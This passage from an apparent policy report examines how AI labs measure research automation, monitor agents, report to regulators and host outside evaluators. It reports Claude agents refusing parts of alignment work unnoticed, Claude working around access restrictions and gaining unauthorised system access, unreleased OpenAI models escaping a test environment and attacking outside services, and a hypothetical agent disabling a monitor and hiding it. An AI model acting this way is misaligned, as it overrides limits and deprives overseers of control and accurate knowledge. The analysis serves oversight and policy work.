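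In the duplicate-code example, the raw material might be a Slack message in which a researcher asks an agent whether the filter helped. The task would go under a heading such as analysis of training experiments. Claude would look for signs of who chose the comparisons and who decided what the scores meant, and the judge would use those signs to choose between level 3 and level 4.

That boundary matters for human direction because level 4 sets no minimum for how closely people must supervise. So in about six months, the share of Anthropic's research in which approval could become a formality without changing the rating rose from almost nothing to a quarter. The index can't show whether approval did become a formality. Anthropic is aware of the danger in general terms. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the concern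 as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

How far to trust the 26 percent depends largely on the judge. Roughly 64 percent or more of the work was at level 3, so even a modest tendency to rate level 3 work too high would matter. If the judge wrongly promoted one in ten level 3 tasks, about 71 percent of the work would really be at level 3 and only about 19 percent at level 4:

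64 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 71

26 − (71 − 64) = 19

The February figure is somewhat reassuring. A judge with the same error rate could have produced a reading below 1 percent only if very little work was at level 3 at the time. Either the judge is fairly accurate at this boundary or the company's research changed enormously in the months before August. Automation rose steeply in either case, so the evidence supports the trend better than the exact level.

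The records may also mislead the judge. Agents log almost everything they do, but two researchers who argue over lunch about whether to believe a result leave no record, so Claude may see more of the AI's contribution than of the people's. Claude could also make the opposite error, because a manager's message saying "go with option B" looks like a human decision even if an agent wrote the options and recommended B. Sorting out these cases would require interviews with the people involved. Anthropic could ask outside researchers to interview staff about a few hundred of the sampled tasks, rate the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how often their ratings agreed with Claude's.

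The index's task list dates from July 2026. If Anthropic keeps using it in future editions, the index will increasingly miss new kinds of work. If Anthropic draws up a new list for each edition, some of the changes in the index will come from the new list rather than from automation. National statistics offices handle the same problem in price indices by calculating both versions for an overlapping period, and Anthropic could do this too.

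### One flagged transcript in 2,000

Anthropic's September report also covered how the company monitors its agents. According to IT之家, one system checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out and can block or change dangerous ones. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month.

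Another system looks at finished work. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts, the records of what agents did, for further examination, and about 50 with the highest priority go to a person. The fraction of flagged transcripts that a human reads by this route is:

50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000

IT之家 also reports that monitoring flags one to two of every thousand units of agent activity. If both figures count activity the same way, about one unit in every one to two million reaches a human reviewer.

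Those fractions make human oversight look weaker than it is, because researchers also see their own agents' work day to day. No company could have people read everything. One full-time reviewer can read 50 transcripts a week at 48 minutes each, so reading all 100,000 in a week would take 2,000 reviewers. Automated triage is therefore unavoidable, and the value of the human review depends on whether the triage picks the right 50.

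A lab could test this by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that triage set aside. Three hundred would be a reasonable start, but if reviewers found no serious case among them, the usual statistical rule of thumb would give 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1 percent. One percent of the remaining 99,950 is still about 1,000 transcripts a week. To lower the limit to 100 a week, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 without finding a serious case. A regulator who wanted one more number from Anthropic could well ask for the result of such a sample, because the published figures measure the volume of monitoring, not its accuracy.

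The block rate, like a count of subversion incidents, covers only what the monitor detects. Including harmless actions, such as opening a file, in the denominator would also lower the rate without making anyone safer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so a reassuring figure from a monitor is weaker evidence than it used to be.

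These systems also look for misbehaviour, which most bad research does not involve. An agent that compares the wrong two training runs isn't threatening a server or breaking a rule, so a security monitor would not normally stop it. Monitoring figures therefore mostly help show whether a lab could notice misbehaviour and halt it, and provide very little evidence about whether people understand the research.

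In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that an action-blocking rate of 0.002 percent would not have revealed. According to a news report carried by Webull, Claude agents refused parts of a task in the company's alignment research, and the people running it did not notice until a manual review three days later. The researchers had been following the project mainly through automated scores and summaries. The agents had done nothing that called for an emergency stop, and a refusal can be a sign of good values, but for three days the people in charge were wrong about what their own project was doing.

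Individual cases are often more informative than rates. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other things, Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers can learn what kinds of things go wrong, but not how many similar cases went undetected.

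### Code, choices and a confused employee

The June report, *When AI builds itself*, drew broader conclusions than the September index from a looser collection of evidence. The widely repeated claim that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase comes from this report. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure because the share depends on which code one counts.

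The report is also inconsistent about its other well-known figure, an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's engineers produce. In one place it compares current output with the average for 2021 to 2025, and in another with 2024 alone. Output per engineer began to climb in 2025, so including that year in the baseline should make the multiple smaller. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, and it matters little because Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But a regulator who wants to compare several companies over several years will need written definitions, since even a single report can use two baselines for its headline figure.

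Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose what to do next, which is more relevant to human direction of research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The suggestion was judged better 51 percent of the time for the best model available in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for the best available in April 2026.

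Anthropic notes that this is not a fair comparison of people and machines, because it picked moments when the people had gone wrong. The improvement between models is still meaningful, since all the models were tested on the same moments. If the improvement continues, researchers will have more reason to accept an agent's advice and less reason to think hard about it first. A lab could then lose human direction of its research through a series of individually sensible decisions.

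Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours. They designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

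On the definition used so far, people had authority over the goals of this project. Whether they directed it in the stronger sense depends on what they could have said about the experiments afterwards, which the score doesn't measure. Anthropic quotes an anonymous employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One remark proves nothing about the company as a whole, but it bears more directly on the condition of understanding than any of the percentages around it, and Anthropic deserves credit for printing it.

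### The fourfold productivity claim

Labs also publish estimates of how much more productive AI makes their staff. These estimates are indirectly relevant to whether humans direct the research, because faster research leaves people less time to judge each result. Outsiders have examined them more closely than the other figures labs publish.

Anthropic's spring 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview cited a staff survey that put the productivity gain at about four times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that readers could not tell what this figure meant or how firmly Anthropic believed it. He distinguishes several things a company might mean by such a claim.

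| Meaning of the claim | What "four times" would amount to |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | AI help is worth as much as having every employee work four times faster without it. |
| Parallel labour acceleration | AI help is worth as much as having four times as many similar employees without it. |
| Current work acceleration | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. |
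| Fraction of work done by AI | There is no simple conversion: AI could write 90 percent of the code without making research ten times faster. |

The differences are large because AI changes which work people choose to do. If an agent makes a chart in two minutes, a researcher may ask for thirty, most of which nobody would have bothered to make by hand. Last week's work would have taken far longer without AI, but the company would not have done most of it and would have lost little. In a 2025 comment at Redwood Research, a reader quoted an earlier view, based on the same reasoning, that engineers' productivity would probably less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code.

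Greenblatt's own estimate of serial labour acceleration was about 1.55 times, with low confidence. To show how much the disagreement matters, Greenblatt uses a simple model in which the speed of research depends on labour and on computing power for experiments:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same amount of computing power, making labour four times faster speeds up research by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and the rest to bigger training runs, which faster staff do not directly affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast:

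2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Applying the same formula to 1.55 gives overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a sign of serious risk. This reading of the survey puts the company well below that level, while the other puts it close. Anthropic had also written that a doubling would need a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Under Greenblatt's model, a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough.

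The exponents are guesses, as Greenblatt says, and plausible alternatives change the answer considerably. Greenblatt's request for better information does not depend on them. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, to state its own view precisely, and ideally to let a third party run the survey.

Anthropic's June report supplied some of this. It said that 130 employees from across the company's research teams, polled in March, had compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. That wording excludes some of the extra charts. The median answer was a gain of four times. Anthropic found the overall claim plausible but expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", which could still mean three or two. A reader commenting at Redwood Research reported that Jack Clark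 of Anthropic had named better data on internal acceleration as one of his priorities for the year. The company has therefore moved in the direction its critic wanted.

METR later estimated, with much deeper access, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, then used Greenblatt's formula to argue that AI's share is below half. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra power accounts for part of the speed-up. Even with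 better measurement, the cause of the acceleration is still disputed, and a published productivity figure cannot settle it.

### Good news for whom?

Labs may understate automation to keep regulators away, but a high figure is also good advertising. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from AI, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as evidence that companies can get more done. In the research report, the same figure was meant to help the public debate the risks. A company can have reasons to exaggerate both what its agents do and how firmly people control them, even in the same document. An outsider therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting every number in the same direction.

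Labs have more room to be selective in the topics they cover than in the numbers they report. OpenAI's report gives figures for running time, spending, experiments and successful tasks, but none for how long people spend reviewing agents' work or how many errors reviewers miss. Two days after the report was published, Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged late the previous week of a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose. The omission does not make any of OpenAI's percentages wrong, but it shows why readers should not assume that a detailed report is complete.

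OpenAI and Anthropic also measure such different things that nobody can say which of them has automated more. Running time per workday can't be converted into a share of tasks at level 4. Both companies use Epoch AI's list of research tasks or its rating scale, which is a start, and Wheatley reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. To include Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a comparison, every company would need to use the same task list, the same rating rules and preferably a judge that none of them had built. Claude currently rates the extent of its own work. Even without bias in its own favor, a model that misreads a certain kind of research when doing it may misread it again when rating it.

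Timing is another weakness. Anthropic publishes its general risk reports every three to six months, and the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months. A reader who relied on a twice-yearly report could have missed the whole rise. Monthly figures for a few measures would be more useful to a regulator than a longer report that arrives after the change.

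Bodkin and colleagues pointed out that neither company has said what level of automation would make it slow down. The early warning threshold that METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed is based on the overall pace of progress. Such a threshold does not specifically protect human direction, because research can speed up while people remain in control and can also lose human direction without speeding up much.

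The labs' chief scientists have begun to discuss limits on their models. In November Pachocki proposed that each lab set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of its training. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's loss curve. Kaplan agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

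This is still only a proposal, and the milestone is the harder half. Labs can calculate loss to several decimal places, but they have no comparable measure of whether people understand and can monitor what their agents do, and the figures they have published so far would not provide one. If each lab also decides for itself when it has reached the milestone, the promise will be only as reliable as the lab's assessment of its own oversight.

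## What governments require labs to disclose

A lab that reports voluntarily on its own automation can leave out an awkward figure or stop reporting, and legal duties limit that freedom. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules for the largest AI developers, and all four sets of rules cover internal deployment to some extent. But they mainly address catastrophes, and none requires a lab to show that people still direct its research.

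### California's confidential summaries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

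The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule". They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The law requires the office to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but does not require it to review these summaries or include them in the anonymised annual report on incidents that it will produce from 2027.

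Most failures to keep humans in charge of research fall outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight", or evading control. A research team that has stopped reading what it approves would not meet this definition unless someone could connect the lapse to one of these outcomes. If the reviewers gave up their oversight themselves, the lapse would not count as a model evading control.

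The law could still affect whether humans direct a lab's research by holding the lab to its own promises. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promised that someone would be able to explain every large training run before approving it, approving a run without that understanding could break the law. But this gives labs a good reason to avoid such specific promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies keep discretion at key decision points and have sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

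According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, earlier versions of the bill required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models and, from 2030, independent audits. Legislators removed both requirements to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the law's main duties.

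### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The bill text published by the New York State Senate copies much of California's wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk, but gives the regulator more power. Labs send their internal-use summaries quarterly to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law allows this for incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries.

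New York also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The regulator will know whom to ask, but the statement does not have to list the models the company uses internally.

Illinois will require labs to undergo an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The governor signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Labs must also send the state's emergency management and homeland security agency regular summaries of the risks of using their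 models internally (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). In both New York and Illinois, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

How much the audit shows about human direction will depend on the standard the auditor uses. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says auditors will assess whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. A lab could comply with a framework that never mentions whether reviewers understand the work. The other two questions give a determined auditor more discretion. If people approve code changes after three minutes' thought, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the control doesn't work, even if every approval is on file.

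### Europe and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out detailed measures for companies that sign it. It is less clear than under American state laws whether these rules cover a model that a lab uses only internally, because much of the Act applies only once a product reaches the market or enters service.

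*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that the Act probably does cover such a model. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use". One exemption covers research and testing before that point, and another covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A lab might argue that its research agents qualify for the second exemption, but Kwon and Casper read it as meant for systems such as models built for safety experiments, not for systems that speed up the development of a commercial model.

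The Act also treats AI systems separately from the models inside them, and its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Giving a model tools and access to company infrastructure would normally amount to building such a system, so most models in serious internal use would be covered. This reading is plausible, but a lab could contest each of its steps.

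The answer matters because the European Code contains the most relevant disclosure requirement in any of these texts. A company's model report must describe how it uses the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). A regulator could learn a good deal about research automation from an honest description. But the report is due when a model is placed on the market. For purely internal systems, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the company's high-level safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. If their reading of Recital 97 is right, regulators could perhaps demand the model report too, but nobody has tested this.

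### Assessments that go out of date

The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use. They require a lab's framework to describe how it reviews risks when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its output. Kwon and Casper also point out that a model may gradually go from being an experiment to being an everyday tool without anyone making a decision that would prompt a review.

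A lab's assessment of a model goes out of date as the lab keeps changing the model. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools and workflows. By March it may be able to do far more than the assessment describes, even though each change looked minor. The state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a change is large enough to require new disclosures. The European Code is more specific, listing access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a model report, but the company still judges whether its safety case, the argument that the model is safe to use, has been materially undermined.

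Quarterly reports can also arrive after the important period has passed. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to the guide to internal-use risk reports by Delaney and colleagues. Six weeks is nearly half a quarter, so a lab could both start using a model internally and announce it between two summaries.

Human direction can decline even if the model doesn't change, as it would if the hypothetical team of five code reviewers had ten times as many changes to check. A reporting rule triggered only by changes in the model would miss this. The rule would also need to be triggered by changes in how people work with the model, such as a sharp fall in review time or a new permission to start training runs.

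Regulators also have trouble knowing which models to ask about, because internal models don't get the attention from customers, journalists and independent testers that models on sale do. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only if they already knew that the developer had a model worth examining. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

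### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a lab with annual revenue of several billion dollars trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In February 2027 it gives the model to its research agents, but it never offers it to customers. Staff in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use the agents to choose, run and analyse experiments. For the table, suppose also that all four jurisdictions' rules apply to the lab, it has signed the European Code, and no serious incident has occurred.

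| Jurisdiction | What the lab must publish | What the regulator receives | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A general framework that covers internal use, but no report on this model | A confidential summary of internal-use risk, quarterly unless the lab specifies another reasonable schedule | None |
| New York | The same | A confidential summary, quarterly unless the office agrees otherwise, and a statement of who the company is | None |
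| Illinois | A similar framework and, from 2028, audit summaries | Regular summaries of internal-use risk | Annual audit from 2028 |
| European Union | Probably nothing about this model | The lab's safety framework, and a detailed model report only if the model counts as placed on the market | Officials may request further documents |

California and New York require a public report on a model only when the lab makes it available to a third party, so neither requires one here. The summaries for regulators also don't have to include much about how the research works. Suppose the lab lets its agents start small training runs without asking, and the number of results per reviewer triples. In its next summary, the lab could truthfully state that it had assessed the risk of catastrophe and still considered it low, and no provision would require it to mention the reviewers.

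Suppose an agent disables a monitor and hides what it has done, and staff discover this and establish the facts on June 10. If the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours, by June 13, and California within 15 days, by June 25. The European Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on severity. But the lab first judges how much the risk increased, and if it decides the increase was immaterial, it may report nothing.

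One incident suggests that a lab can have a serious failure without reaching these thresholds. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded in a 2026 report on automated AI research that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Most categories of critical incident in these laws require an injury, a death or catastrophic damage. The category for deceptive models requires no injury, so a regulator might have argued that it applied, but the regulator would first have had to learn about the incident.

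### Voluntary promises in Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law in force, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

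The Accord could put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them, and it also covers Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company. But it is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without breaking a law. Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards will largely determine whether the Accord is useful for checking human direction. If they require evidence that reviewers examine AI-written research, the auditors will have something to test. Companies could easily meet a standard that requires only a safety team and a sign-off procedure by approving research without properly reviewing it.

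Congress is considering binding rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require labs to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of internal-use risk and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to IFP. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would go further on automation by requiring labs to report any internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The government would then learn that a model could take over much of the research, but not whether people had let it do so.

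### What fuller disclosure would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose asking labs 15 questions, in four categories, about the models that do their research and engineering. The questions also cover publicly available models if the lab relies on them for privileged tasks such as writing training code or testing other models. This is sensible, because otherwise a lab could avoid the questions by releasing a model to customers while the lab's own agents continued to use it.

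| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | What it would show about human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and their share of the company's internal AI use | How much research the agents could take over |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and how much of their work experts review | How often people are in a position to intervene |
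| Safeguards | What monitoring exists, and how the lab has tried to defeat it | Whether people could detect a problem and stop it |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the lab responds to worrying behaviour | Which decisions the lab reserves for people |

Four of the 15 questions would come first because they offer large benefits at little cost or risk to the company. One is what proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the software and procedures that produce new models) a human expert reviews, and by what methods. The part about methods is essential because the invented team could truthfully answer 100 percent to the first part, but would have more difficulty describing its method without revealing the problem. A regulator could make evasion even harder by asking for the median review time.

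The guide by Delaney and colleagues offers a single standard for the internal-use risk reports that California, New York and the European Code call for, so a lab would not have to write three different documents. Whenever a lab began using a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would write a report arguing that using the model was safe. Charnock and colleagues support a similar approach, with a report every 90 days or whenever use changes significantly, whichever comes first. If little had changed, the lab could mostly reaffirm its previous safety case, which would keep routine reports short. It would still have to report new uses on privileged tasks, even if it thought the old safety case covered them.

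IFP's list is the most ambitious. Besides risk management and incidents, it covers AI's general capabilities, its ability to do AI research, the extent of automation at each company, and the documents that describe how models should behave. Two of its measures are especially relevant here: how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and how computing power is split between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people. A rising share for AI-designed experiments would show agents taking over choices that a count of code changes would miss, although someone would have to decide how to classify experiments that a person and an agent designed together.

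IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents. Publishing figures on human review would therefore be voluntary. A lab with careful reviewers would probably publish them, but a lab whose reviewers had stopped reading what they review would have a strong reason to withhold them. A legal duty to report a few of these figures confidentially to a regulator would cover both labs without exposing their research plans.

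### Who should see the reports?

Confidential reporting lets a lab describe a weak monitor to a regulator without showing attackers how to avoid it, and admit to a poor review process without attracting bad press. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if one lab publicly revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might speed up their own automation.

The drawback of confidential disclosure is that outsiders must rely entirely on the regulator to scrutinize it. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York receive summaries rather than test results, methods or incident logs, and that neither law provides a way to verify the companies' account. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential summary, but the public can't tell whether anyone has read it. Regulators in other industries get much more information. American nuclear inspectors work on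 site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed protocols before and during trials. Both arrangements protect commercial secrets while letting officials examine the evidence behind a company's claims.

IFP generally favours public disclosure and argues that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. This is persuasive for broad figures, such as the share of pipeline changes that experts review, since a competitor can do little with them, but much less so for detailed permission lists or the results of attempts to defeat a monitor. Labs could reasonably publish the broad figures and the method behind them, and give the regulator the underlying records. The regulator could also publish the date of each filing, the number of models it covered and whether officials had asked for more, so that outsiders, including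 rival labs, could see whether someone was checking.

### Is this just paperwork?

Sceptics have a good case that these duties will mostly produce documents. Companies write their own frameworks, judge when a model has changed enough to matter, and summarise their own assessments. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A compliance department could meet every deadline without speaking to the people who approve the agents' work. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a record that regulators can use against them later. That seems too optimistic, because the record deters a lab only if someone eventually finds out what happened. Even then, the California and New York laws excuse a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable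 under the circumstances, so a regulator might have to argue that the company should have looked more closely at its own reviewers.

Still, a lab that has to report how much of its agents' work people review must first find out, and may discover that approval has become a formality. Fixed questions would also make selective reporting harder, because a lab that skipped one would leave a visible blank. If a lab answered falsely, an employee who knew the truth would have a specific breach of the law to report.

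Reporting duties offer much less protection against a concealed automated project, since a lab willing to hide one would presumably also lie in its reports. This is a reason to add other checks and to give regulators enough staff to follow up. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, a budget of at least $84 million a year and the power to place its staff inside frontier labs.

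The value of a reporting duty therefore depends heavily on what labs must report. A quarterly statement that catastrophic risk remains low is little more than paperwork if nobody can see how the lab reached that conclusion. If labs had to report how many pipeline changes experts reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many changes the experts rejected, they could answer easily but would find it hard to fake the numbers for long, especially if an auditor sampled the records. New York may be able to act first, because its new office can make rules and could try to add those three numbers to the summaries that labs must already send.

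## Outside evaluators working inside the lab

A regulator who receives a lab's figures on human review still needs someone to compare them with the lab's records. The obvious candidates are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with almost the same access as its staff. Anthropic announced such access for a team from METR in October 2026, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. The evaluators' published work has mostly covered the speed of research and misbehaving models. None of it directly tests whether people are in charge of the research, though METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic comes closest.

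### From a company's claim to a public report

An assessment begins with the company's own claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight numbered claims that the danger from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) is low. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The format helps outside evaluators because they can accept one claim and reject another.

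Apollo Research is organising its work at OpenAI on the same principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. Without that list, a reader who sees three claims confirmed might assume that someone had checked the fourth.

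Suppose a lab claims that a person who understands the work reviews every change its agents make to the training pipeline. An evaluator with a company laptop could open the review software, pick 200 approvals at random, check how long each one took, and ask the reviewers about a dozen of them. At the invented team with five reviewers, the evaluator would soon notice the three-minute reviews, while someone with only the lab's written report would see a review rate of 100 percent.

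The evaluator then has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. METR assesses separately whether a company has supplied adequate information and whether the company has reasoned well from that information, and recommends ways to reduce the risk. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also try to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence the public cannot see.

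Before publication, the company reads the evaluator's draft, corrects errors and may redact parts of it. The company's own document can also change at this stage. When METR (2025) first reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both texts went through several revisions. It is good for a company to fix a weak argument after criticism, but readers of the final versions may not learn how weak the argument was. METR's later practice of publishing its original review alongside the updated one is a good safeguard against this.

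### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the weeks before its release. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped their test environment, so a test just before release would have come after the damage. Apollo argues from this incident that testing finished models comes too late. METR had already argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

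Evaluators had started to look at internal models before the incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The assessment was a pilot covering one month, and an assessment that short can easily miss a change in how a lab works.

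Preparing records for an outside evaluator can reveal incidents that a lab's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case that was by then seven months old.

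Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed them, and the company found no other case as severe. METR did not discover the fourth incident, and Anthropic might have found it anyway. But preparing a complete file for an outsider led staff to recheck what their automated search had covered, which is a modest argument for having outsiders request complete files.

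### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

A year earlier, outside testers had much weaker rights. Under the contracts quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers needed the company's written approval for any publication, and the output of an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI offered all of them payment or free use of its models whatever the result, and some declined.

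Anthropic's new terms give METR much more freedom. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. It cannot veto what METR publishes, and it may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

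OpenAI divided the work by topic. Its agreements, signed on November 16, give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Besides Apollo and METR, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how models behave.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Size and length | Publication and redaction |
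|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Six people, with ongoing access | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto and can redact only in preset categories. |
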